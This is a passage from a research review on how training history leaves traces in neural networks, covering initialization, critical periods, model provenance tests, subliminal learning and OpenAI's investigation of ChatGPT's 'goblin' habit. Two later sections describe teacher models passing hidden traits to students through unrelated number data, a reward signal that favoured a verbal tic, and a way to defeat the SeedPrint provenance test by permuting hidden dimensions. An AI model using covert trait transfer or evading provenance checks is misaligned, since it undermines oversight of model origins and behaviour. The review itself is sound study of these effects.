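A larger study seems to point the other way. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found that an ordinary, well-tuned training recipe can remove all visible effect of the scale of the starting weights. They multiplied the random starting weights by different amounts, covering 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, and trained ten seeds at each scale. Their measure was

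spread = highest mean test accuracy at any scale − lowest mean test accuracy at any scale

Most of the runs trained ResNet-9, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the networks classified over 99.5% of their training images correctly at every scale. But their test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged.

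Other optimisers removed most of the effect. Under the same conditions, the spread was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with its variant AdamW and 4.0 with Muon, a newer optimiser. Well-tuned gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and random alterations to the images, had a spread of 0.0 and the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%. Das and colleagues chose the low learning rate to expose the effect, so the spread of 26.5 points doesn't reflect normal practice.

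The size of the final weights followed the same pattern. Under gradient descent with a low learning rate, networks that started with larger weights also finished with larger ones. Under Adam and related optimizers, weights that started at different scales moved towards a common size.

### Three clocks instead of epochs

Das and colleagues explain these results with three running totals, which they call clocks. Each adds up the strength of one process that erases the effect of the starting scale. Here η is the learning rate at each step and λ is the weight decay rate.

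| Process | Clock |
|---|---|
| Noise and finite steps in gradient descent | sum of η² over all steps ÷ batch size |
| Weight decay | λ × sum of η over all steps |
| Rescaling of steps by Adam-type optimisers | sum of η over all steps |

The first two formulas match the earlier model with two weights in a row. In that model, each finite step changes w1² − w2² in proportion to η², and weight decay changes it in proportion to λη. Adam breaks the balance between the two weights' gradients, so each Adam step can change w1² − w2² in proportion to η. Batch size matters because smaller batches give noisier gradients.

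Epochs (passes through the data) are the wrong unit because a clock can advance by very different amounts during one epoch. Raising the learning rate tenfold makes the gradient-descent clock run 100 times as fast. Halving the batch size makes it run four times as fast, because it doubles both the number of steps in an epoch and the effect of each step.

The table below shows readings for ResNet-9, without accounting for learning rate decay. The Adam reading is calculated from the study's settings, and the others come directly from the study.

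| Training | Epochs | Clock reading | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 0.001, batch 128 | 300 | 0.0007 (gradient descent) | 26.5 |
| The same, but longer | 5,000 | 0.012 (gradient descent) | about 26 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.01, batch 16 | 300 | 4.7 (gradient descent) | 9.7 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.01, batch 128, λ = 0.001 | 300 | 0.94 (weight decay) | 17.4 |
| The same with λ = 0.005 | 300 | 4.7 (weight decay) | below 1 |
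| Adam, η = 0.001, batch 128 | 300 | 94 (Adam) | 4.3 |

The 5,000-epoch run advanced the gradient-descent clock only to 0.012, while 300 epochs with a higher learning rate and smaller batches advanced it to 4.7. Readings from different clocks are not interchangeable, since training to 4.7 on the weight-decay clock removed far more of the spread than training to 4.7 on the gradient-descent clock.

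Das and colleagues found that the curves for five batch sizes roughly lined up when they plotted the networks' sensitivity to the starting scale against these clocks, but not against epochs. The formulas are exact only for small linear networks, and all the experiments used one family of classifiers on one dataset, so the formulas are best treated as a rough guide to which settings erase more.

### Why these results do not conflict

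Das and colleagues changed the scale of the starting weights, while Mutlu kept the starting weights fixed and changed the order of two later tasks.

The two studies also measured different things. The effect of history on accuracy had nearly disappeared in Mutlu's networks too, with a gap of only 0.18 points after 50,000 shared steps. The lasting difference was in their internal arrangement, which a spread in accuracy doesn't measure. Das and colleagues also averaged over ten seeds at each scale, so all of those networks could differ internally even with a spread of 0.0.

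The settings also differed in that Mutlu used no weight decay, so there was none to erase the effects of earlier training. But adding it would not necessarily erase a trace of the task order. In the earlier model of the horse and the watermark, the trace that decided the answers on unfamiliar pictures survived weight decay. A training recipe that passes Das and colleagues' test may therefore still produce a network with a rule it learned by chance.

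### History in quantities that do not affect the output

A difference between two copies doesn't prove that anyone could work out one copy's history by examining it alone. Yoav Ger and Omri Barak, who wrote the earlier study of paired recurrent networks, tested this directly in *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs*. They described each network with ten numbers calculated from its weights. Some of these numbers determine the network's output, and the rest affect only how it would learn in future.

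Task A was to remember the sign of the latest pulse in the input, task B was to add up the input over time, and the shared task C was to imitate a third network. Ger and Barak trained a simple classifier on the ten numbers from 20 such networks after task C, to predict which task each network had learned first.

At first, the classifier succeeded with either kind of number, because the outputs had not fully converged and tiny differences between them revealed the history. When Ger and Barak added a little noise, its accuracy fell to chance for the numbers that determine the output but stayed high for the others. This is stronger evidence than Mutlu's score that the history can be read, though it comes from simulating equations for the ten numbers and not from ordinary training of full networks.

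Simpler networks without any nonlinear function kept no such record. Ger and Barak trained one on a task, then on a variant, then on the original task again. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, all ten numbers returned exactly to their values after the first stage. This happened because preserved quantities, like those discussed earlier, tie the numbers that don't affect the output to the starting weights, regardless of the task in between.

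Adding noise to the correct answers or using Adam broke this tie, and the numbers that don't affect the output could then drift during later training. In this model, these departures from smooth gradient descent erase traces of the starting weights, but also let later stages of training leave their own.

The way a network learns can also affect how compactly it stores the same features. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, compared networks that improved steadily with networks that grokked, improving suddenly after a long delay. Both kinds learned the same features on the study's two tasks, but the researchers could compress the steadily improving networks by up to a factor of 25, five times as much as the grokked ones.

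*Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract that adds a third task, gives an especially clear example. The networks had to classify snapshots of a simple model of a magnet. Both those that grokked and those that learned steadily came to calculate the snapshot's energy, but they encoded it differently. A researcher who asked only which features the networks had would conclude that the path made no difference. However, some setting has to differ for one network to grok and another to learn steadily, and that setting could affect the encoding directly.

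### Early damage and how to undo it

In biology, a critical period is an early stage of life when a sensory problem such as a cataract can do permanent harm. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred photographs for varying numbers of epochs and then on sharp ones for another 160, so every network saw the sharp photographs equally often.

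If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final accuracy was much worse, with up to three times as many errors. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began late in training.

Early training on other kinds of bad data did less damage than blur. Networks recovered fully from upside-down photographs, and replacing the photographs with random noise was also less harmful. Achille and colleagues suggest that noise contains nothing to learn, whereas blurred photographs lead a network to learn that fine detail doesn't exist. After a long period of blur, the network's answers depended mostly on its top layer, and they still did after training switched to sharp photographs.

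They concluded that no amount of further training could repair the damage. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect but nearly closed the gap in accuracy by resetting the learning rate when the photographs became sharp. The rate had been falling by 3% per epoch since the beginning of training, so a longer period of blur would otherwise have meant smaller steps afterwards.

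The gradient-descent clock suggests why a reset could help so much. After 100 epochs of blur, the learning rate in this schedule is down to about 5% of its starting value. The next 160 epochs then advance the clock by only about 0.2% as much as 160 epochs from the start of training would. The networks received the full number of sharp photographs, but had little opportunity to change in response. (This assumes that the clock applies to damage from blur as well as to the scale of the starting weights, which Das and colleagues did not test.)

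Achille and colleagues also found critical periods with a constant learning rate and with Adam, so a falling rate can't be the whole explanation. The size of the steps after the damage may matter more than whether the rate falls. Pawlak found that recovery improved as he reset the learning rate to higher values, while resetting it to a very low value could make matters worse. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) attributes critical periods mainly to the depth of the network and the structure of the data.

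Clean data can also cause lasting harm if the network sees only part of it at first. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained classifiers on half of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it, which is called a warm start, and compared them with classifiers trained on all the data from fresh random weights. Both groups fitted the training images perfectly, but with the Adam optimizer the warm-started networks reached 74.4% accuracy on new images and the fresh ones 78.0%. With plain gradient descent, the figures were 51.7% and 56.2%. Even a few epochs on half of the data did some damage.

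Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes that closed this gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch. The networks' final weights also correlated little with their weights from the first stage, so the networks had apparently recovered by losing most of what they had learned. Pawlak's reset removed the whole gap in a similar warm-start experiment and may have worked the same way. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore many of the conditions of early training.

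A gentler remedy is to multiply all the weights by a number between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise before training on the new data. Ash and Adams showed that this closes the gap while still saving time. In simple ReLU networks, the shrinking by itself leaves the predicted class of every image unchanged, so it doesn't discard what the network has learned. It does make the network less confident, so new and old images have a more equal influence on the next stage of training.

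In another experiment, Pawlak blurred only some classes of photograph during the early epochs. The finished networks still had high overall accuracy but confused the affected classes with others, and resetting the learning rate helped less. Because high overall accuracy can hide early damage, a researcher who suspects it should test the affected classes separately.

Results from speech models are mixed. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) found no clear critical period in models trained on recordings of speech to children. Models that encountered a second language later even tended to distinguish its sounds better. However, *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models kept traces of an early language after switching completely to another, even when they had no measurable skill left in the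 early one. These traces could still support later learning.

The position of a training stage can matter even when its content is the same. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), training language models on abstract, non-linguistic data before their language training improved their later question-answering scores. Training on the same data after language training gave no average improvement. All the models had the same final stage, fine-tuning on questions, but much less training separated the abstract data from that stage when the abstract data came after language training.

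### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim about training history, that it determines whether a network has an orderly internal structure at all. The paper bases this claim on networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and a program called NEAT produced the next set by altering and combining the networks that generated them.

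Each of these networks draws one picture. Its input is the position of a point, and its output is the colour there. A researcher can therefore display any neuron's activation as a picture too, and see what the neuron does for every possible input. One of the pictures users bred was a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network of the same layered form, starting from new random weights, to produce the same picture by gradient descent. The two skulls look identical, but the networks' neurons differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and remains, and individual neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides match only at the output.

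In the bred network, changing one weight opens the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained network, changing any single weight distorts the picture without producing a meaningful variation. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation, because it handles one regularity in several places and mixes up things that should be independent. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

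Combining the activity of the trained network's neurons into its main directions did not reveal any orderly structure that was missing from the individual neurons. Moving the weights in random directions distorted the trained network's skull, while the bred network's skull still varied in meaningful ways. The same contrast appeared with a butterfly and an apple.

They attribute the difference to the order of learning. In the skull's lineage, symmetric pictures came first, then something like a face, then the skull. Each new picture could build on regularities already in the network. Gradient descent trained directly on the finished picture, so nothing in the training favored learning symmetry before the details of each side.

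The two kinds of structure seem to affect later training differently. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly switched networks between training on a variation of their picture and training on the original, using only part of the picture. They then checked the part the networks had not practised. Bred networks kept it much better than trained networks that had started with the same output. Training fresh networks to copy the bred networks' internal activity also reduced forgetting, which suggests that the structure itself provides the protection.

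Lehman and Stanley illustrate the limits of this protection with a network built by hand to compute absolute values, in which one weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. Training on positive numbers alone can correctly change the slope for negative numbers too. But if the new slope is too far from the old one, gradient descent also changes other weights and destroys the shared structure.

These experiments show that networks with the same output can differ greatly inside, and that the difference can matter later. They don't show that the order of learning caused the difference, because the bred and trained skulls differ in much more than their histories. People selected the bred skull for its appearance, while training only reduced an error in the other. NEAT also began with a small network and added neurons and connections, so it determined the wiring as well as the weights.

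Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that NEAT's gradual growth may have contributed. They cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT had to reproduce fixed target pictures without human selection. The resulting networks were larger and less economical than those Picbreeder's users had produced, which suggests that NEAT alone is not enough.

Later work shows that the wiring matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a bred network, replaced its other weights with random ones and trained it with Adam. Some symmetric, orderly features returned, although the network had never gone through the skull's ancestry. Part of that history may survive in the wiring, which is itself a product of the ancestry. But Do and colleagues also obtained more orderly features from an ordinary trained network with no bred ancestor,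 by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others and retraining the rest.

Human taste may be less important. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder process with AI models choosing the pictures. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its parts were less neatly separated than the original's.

Giving two networks the same final phase of training could isolate the effect of learning order. The networks would start with identical wiring and weights, and both would learn by gradient descent. One would first learn a series of the skull's ancestors, beginning with the symmetric ones, while the other trained on the skull for the same number of steps. Both would then train on the skull with identical settings. If only the first network had symmetric features in its early layers, and this happened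 with most seeds, the order of learning would be enough to explain those features.

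## Reading training history from a finished model

Researchers can recover some of a model's training history without checkpoints or reruns. How much they can recover depends on whether they have the weights, can only query the model, or have only text it produced. Most methods need something to compare the model with, such as the exact order of one run's training data or one set of starting weights. These methods can support or reject a suspected history, but they can't reconstruct an unknown one.

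### Testing for one run's data order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) presents a test of whether a language model descends from a particular training run. (A palimpsest is a reused parchment that still shows traces of earlier writing.) A developer could use the test to check whether another company's chatbot is a fine-tuned copy of its own model.

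The test works because language models memorise recent training examples better than older ones. The probability a model gives a text usually jumps when the model trains on it, then falls slowly as training continues. A finished model therefore tends to give slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in the run than to similar texts from earlier.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's run. If it is true, and the developer shuffled the data at random, the suspect model's probabilities can't depend on the order that the shuffle happened to produce. This holds for any data, even if the suspect model trained on exactly the same texts in another order. The test statistic is

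ρ = rank correlation between the log probability of each text and its position in the training run

A rank correlation (Spearman's) replaces each value with its rank before calculating the correlation. With n texts, the significance of ρ depends on

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With ρ = 0.01, a thousand texts give a t of 0.3, which could easily occur by chance. A million texts give a t of 10, which would occur by chance about once in 10²³ tries.

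Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. To reduce this noise, the researchers subtracted the log probabilities given by a reference model known to be independent of the run. This cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

Two public Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights trained on much the same text in different orders. One used a large text collection called the Pile, and the other used a version with duplicates removed. The second model's probabilities correlated clearly with the order of its training data, while the first model's had almost no correlation with that order.

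The test also exposed an apparent labelling error. The documentation for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights lists the deduplicated data as its training set, but the model's probabilities matched the order of the full version (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Researchers who study repeated runs could use the test to check other models' labels.

Kuditipudi and colleagues then tried the test on models that other people had fine-tuned. With queries totalling 100,000 tokens, 25 of the 29 Pythia descendants had p-values of at most 10⁻⁸. The other four were all of the smallest size, 1.4 billion weights. In three of them, fine-tuning had weakened the result only by making the model much worse at predicting the original kind of text, raising its loss from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. With 5 million tokens, all 12 descendants of OLMo, another open model, had p-values below 10⁻⁴.

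The tester sets the false positive rate by choosing a threshold. If the shuffle was random, a threshold of 10⁻⁸ would wrongly flag one independent model in 100 million. The tester needs the training order and the probabilities that the suspect model gives to chosen texts. If a service returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from its answers.

Detection is much harder with only text that someone else has already generated. One version of the test counts how many eight-token sequences in the text also appear in each training batch, and correlates the counts with the order of the batches. The paper says this takes several hundred thousand tokens, but in its main experiment the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million. After the model had trained for 43,000 steps beyond the 100,000 that the test covered, the median p-value was 0.29 even with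 19 million tokens.

Another version retrains the last part of the run several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. For small models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. For an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, although a quarter of the p-values were above 0.06. In the small models, fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the original amount of data made this version ineffective, even with 32,000 tokens.

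### How recently a model learned something

The order test checks whether a model came from a given run. A model's activations can also show which stage of training introduced a particular item. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a public model with about a billion weights, in six stages. Each stage taught the model facts about a different group of famous people. They replaced each real name with an invented one so the model couldn't use what it already knew.

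After the last stage, the researchers asked the model about each invented name, using a question it had not seen in training, such as "What does … mean?" They averaged the activations for the names from each stage and measured where the six averages lay along the direction from the stage 1 average to the stage 6 average. The averages lay in order of training and, in a suitable two-dimensional view, close to a straight line. Choosing this direction guarantees that stages 1 and 6 will be far apart, but it doesn't guarantee that the others will lie between them in order. A direction calculated from only stages 5 and 6 also put the earlier stages in the right order.

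The direction carried over to other fine-tuning runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues calculated it from two runs and applied it to four, each with its own invented names, and the stages were in order in every run. But all four runs began from the same pretrained model. The researchers suspect that the direction already existed in that model, and that models trained from scratch on different data would not share it.

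Individual names overlap a lot, which the averages don't show, so the researchers also trained probes to tell the stages apart. A probe distinguished stage 1 from stage 6 with over 90% accuracy on names it had not seen. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate, especially early ones. The result also held for Qwen2.5 models and, at about 85% accuracy, for an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

To test whether the probe was only detecting that the model was more confident about recent names or had larger activations for them, the researchers selected its training examples so that the two groups had matching distributions of six properties of the activations. In a separate test, they matched seven properties of the model's output scores, including measures of its confidence. At eight of the last ten token positions, neither kind of matching reduced accuracy more than discarding the same number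 of examples at random. Accuracy fell to 50%, the chance level, if the model had learned all the names together from the start, if it had not been fine-tuned, or if the stage labels were shuffled.

But the direction also reflects how long the model trained on a stage. Training again on an old stage moved that stage's average to the recent end, and training on a stage for 15 epochs instead of 5 moved its average further toward that end. A long early stage could therefore be mistaken for a more recent one.

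Further training on all six groups together weakened the trace without removing it. After 30 epochs, the probe's accuracy on stages 1 and 6 had fallen to about 63%, too low to date a single name reliably. If errors on different names were independent, though, a majority vote over 101 names from the same stage would be right more than 99% of the time. The training used no weight decay, so this experiment can't show whether the trace would survive weight decay.

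This method needs access to the activations and a set of items whose training stage is already known. The trace was much weaker for individual training examples. When both stages covered the same people but used different questions about them, a probe correctly identified which stage had contained a given question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that weak trace.

### Traces of the starting weights

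Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that a fingerprint of the random starting weights survives training. When they fed random tokens to an untrained GPT-2-style network, its most common prediction came up 58.5 times as often as it would by chance, and another seed gave a different most common prediction.

The bias comes mainly from functions such as ReLU that treat positive and negative values differently. Because a ReLU layer's outputs average above zero, the next layer of random weights pushes every input in a common direction. In a simplified network, two unrelated inputs have an expected cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one ReLU layer. Attention strengthens the effect because averaging over many tokens cancels their differences and keeps what they share. Averaging over 128 tokens raises the cosine similarity to about 0.98. The random weights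 determine the common direction, so it differs between seeds.

The fingerprint test, called SeedPrint, compares two networks' hidden states, the activations in their final layers:

1. Feed the same random inputs to both networks.
2. In each network, find the hidden dimensions with the highest average values, and keep those that are on both lists.
3. For each of these dimensions, measure how well the two networks agree on which inputs produce higher values.
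4. Check whether the agreement is higher than the same procedure gives for two tables of random numbers.

Li, Tong and colleagues trained four networks on the same roughly 10 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a p-value below 0.01 as a match.

| Starting weights | Trained network | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 | Seed 42 | 0.00000002 |
| Seed 123 | Seed 123 | 0.000007 |
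| Seed 1000 | Seed 1000 | 0.0006 |
| Seed 2000 | Seed 2000 | 0.0000000004 |
| Seed 123 | Seed 1000 | 0.385 |
| Seed 1000 | Seed 2000 | 0.035 |
| Seed 42 | Seed 123 | 0.426 |
| Seed 2000 | Seed 42 | 0.388 |

The test was right in all eight comparisons, but its error rate remains uncertain. It made no false matches in four comparisons, which is compatible with a true false-match rate as high as 53%. The p-values would bound that rate more tightly if unrelated trained networks behaved like random numbers, but unrelated networks that learn from the same data might still come to agree slightly.

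These networks used a Llama-style design, in which the bias before training was much weaker. An untrained network of that type produced its most frequent token at most 9 times in 10,000, compared with several hundred for the GPT-2 design. The fingerprint therefore doesn't seem to depend on a strong bias toward particular tokens.

The researchers also compared Llama-2-7B with models that others had derived from it. After further training on up to 1.8 billion tokens, the p-values were below 10⁻⁴⁰. The match was weaker in the two models with the most further training, with p-values of 0.0005 after 48 billion tokens and 0.002 after 500 billion. These results support SeedPrint as a test of descent, but they can't show that the starting weights left the trace, because the derived models also inherited everything that Llama-2 had learned.

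SeedPrint requires access to hidden states and a candidate ancestor. It compares dimensions by index, so someone could defeat the test as described by reordering a model's hidden dimensions consistently throughout the network, which leaves the outputs unchanged. A tester with both models' weights could try to match up the dimensions before running the test.

### Telling runs apart by their text

Chance differences between runs also affect the text that models generate. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained billion-weight language models on the same 100 billion tokens. They generated up to a million texts from each of three models and trained a classifier to tell which model had produced a text. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

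The classifier was right for 46.1% of new texts when the models differed in both starting weights and data order, and for 39.9% when only the starting weights differed. A simpler classifier that used only token counts did nearly as well, with 44.5% and 38.0%, so the models differed largely in how often they used certain words or parts of words. Token counts distinguished the models about as well when only the data order differed as when both factors did. By comparison, a classifier identified texts from six public model families, trained on different data, with 85.0% accuracy (chance was 16.7%).

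At 39.9% accuracy, the classifier's result for a single text is very weak evidence of which model produced it, but its results for many texts from the same model can be strong evidence. Suppose the classifier's errors are independent and split equally between the two wrong models. Out of 1,000 texts, it would assign about 399 to the right model and 300 to each of the others, so the model it chose most often would almost always be the right one.

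This method requires no access to the weights, but the classifier needs many examples from every candidate model. Its accuracy also falls as the models are trained for longer. Suzuki and colleagues found this decline in further models that they trained on a trillion tokens and tested at six points, starting at 10 billion. It occurred both when only the starting weights differed and when only the data order did.

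### Why hidden states and text can give different answers

Suzuki and colleagues report that differences between runs fade in the text they produce, while Li, Tong and colleagues claim that a fingerprint of the starting weights persists in the hidden states. These can both be true, because training pushes the outputs of every run towards the same distribution of text, but many arrangements of the hidden states can produce the same outputs. The earlier model with two weights in a row is a simple case of this.

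The two studies also overlap less in training length than their claims suggest. Li, Tong and colleagues compared their networks with the starting weights after about 10 billion tokens of training. Suzuki and colleagues first tested their longer runs at that same point, when the text still differed noticeably too. Neither result shows whether SeedPrint could match a model to its starting weights after a trillion tokens. Applying both methods to the same long runs would settle this.

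### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared starting point can also affect what one model learns from another's output. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors reported that a language model could pass on a preference to another model through unrelated data. They called this subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it may name cats as its favourite animal more often afterwards.

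The effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same one, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. An invented model shows why this could matter. It has one trainable weight, w, and two outputs:

A = a × w

B = b × w

In this example, A = wa stands for the trait and B = wb for the unrelated data. The teacher and student both start with w = 1, a = 1 and b = 2. Training the teacher to raise A from 1 to 1.1 moves w to 1.1, which also raises B from 2 to 2.2. If the student then learns to match the teacher's B by changing w, its A rises to 1.1 too, although it never trained on A. A student that starts with b = −2 instead has to move w to −1.1 to match B, so its A falls to −1.1.

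Cloud and co-authors' theorem makes a similar argument for larger networks. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains that it rests on the alignment between two gradients at the shared starting weights, one for imitating the teacher and one for acquiring the trait. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let g be the gradient of an output on some unrelated input. The teacher's output on that input has then changed by about g·d, the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared error, its weights move by a positive multiple of (g·d) × g. The part of this movement that lies along d is proportional to

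(g·d)²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the trait or leaves it unaffected, but doesn't move it away. If the student starts from other weights, its gradient is different and the guarantee disappears.

The argument covers only one small step and doesn't determine how large the effect will be. Experiments with handwritten digits test it over longer training. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a version in which the teacher has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student starts from the same random weights and is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Students in this type of experiment can gain some ability to classify digits, even though their digit outputs are never trained directly.

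The effect is much less dependable in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that it depends on how the student is fine-tuned. LoRA fine-tuning freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions it can use. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights produced no effect.

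The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) mattered too. The figure was 50.4% when the tests used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, and 12.9% without it. Nief and colleagues also found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports transfer in a Llama model. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.3 times as strong in that model and 1.9 times as strong in Gemma, a Google model.

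The lack of any effect under ordinary fine-tuning is consistent with the theorem, which allows the movement to be too small to notice. But it means a shared start isn't enough to explain the results in language models.

A shared start may not be necessary either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that traits can pass between different models when the questions cover a wide range of topics. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism and New York City passed between model families. That experiment used normal-looking text instead of numbers, so ordinary clues could more easily survive the filtering.

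Another LessWrong post, *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, tested the role of the starting weights more directly with five PolyPythias runs of the 410-million-weight model. It paired every run as teacher with every run as student. Students did not learn consistently better from a teacher with their own seed, and most of the transfer occurred among seeds 3 and 4, which appear to be the two outlier runs described earlier. The result may reflect how those runs went wrong, so it is weak evidence about starting weights in general, and it covers only one trait.

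Subliminal learning would make a poor test of whether two models share an origin. The test requires fine-tuning one of the models, its error rate is unknown, and a change of prompt or LoRA rank can hide the effect. Subliminal learning has also occurred between model families, so a positive result doesn't prove a shared origin.

### Identifying a run without explaining its behaviour

A trace can identify a training run without affecting what the model can do. The three models that Suzuki and colleagues trained with different seeds differed by less than 2 percentage points on five tests of common sense and by 3.6 points on a sixth, yet a classifier could tell their texts apart. The order test can also identify a run from a correlation of 0.01, but that correlation alone does not show what skills the model has. Researchers still need ablations and diagnostic inputs to show that an accident of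 history affects behaviour.

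## Tracing an odd habit of a deployed model to its cause

A company that notices a strange habit in a large model it has already released usually can't afford to retrain the model with ten different random seeds. But it has evidence that outsiders lack, including conversation logs and the training data and rewards. OpenAI used this evidence to find out why the models behind ChatGPT kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Users reported lines such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

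The main source is OpenAI's own account, *Where the goblins came from*, which it published on 29 April 2026, a day after Wired reported that the company was instructing a model not to mention goblins. Outsiders can't check its figures because the logs and training data are private. Press reports such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* repeat the figures without adding measurements.

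### Measuring the habit

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. They propose two measures:

incidence = responses that contain the expression / all responses

unwarranted incidence = responses with at least one unnecessary use / all responses

Mentioning goblins is appropriate when someone asks about a fantasy game, so the second measure isolates a habit better, but it requires judging each response.

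OpenAI reports that "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more common, after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The first figure means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI gives no starting rate, so the word could still have been very rare. The comparison is also only a correlation. Users may have asked about different things after the launch, and if the new model wrote longer answers, it had more chances to use any word. Giving the old and new models the same prompts and counting mentions per thousand words would remove these differences.

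The choice of words to check was partly luck. Users had complained that the model was too familiar with them, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words. Only a later search turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre", "pigeon" and "frog", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidate expressions in one sample of text and measuring them in another.

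### Finding where it concentrates

Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which responses contained them. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average number of mentions per response was therefore far higher than elsewhere:

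(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78 times as high

This shows where to look but doesn't identify the cause. The wording of the prompt alone might lead the model to use creature metaphors, or people who choose a nerdy personality might ask more questions about fantasy games. Sending the same questions to the model with and without the prompt would remove the differences between users. Repeating this with a version of the model from before the personality training would separate the effect of the wording from that of the training.

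### Comparing rewards for the same task

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model usually answers each task several times, which makes a matched comparison possible:

uplift = average reward of answers with a creature word − average reward of answers to the same task without one

OpenAI compared how its rewards scored answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

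OpenAI doesn't give the size of the uplift or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2% is 21, with positive uplift in 16. If creature words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would show positive uplift only 1.3% of the time, and the same share of a larger number would be even less likely. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although the result is somewhat less surprising because OpenAI picked this reward after comparing it with others.

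The comparison rules out the possibility that tasks calling for goblins simply tend to earn higher rewards. The result is still a correlation, because answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have earned the higher reward. A direct test would replace "little goblin" with "little nuisance" in the same answer and score it again, which requires no training. OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

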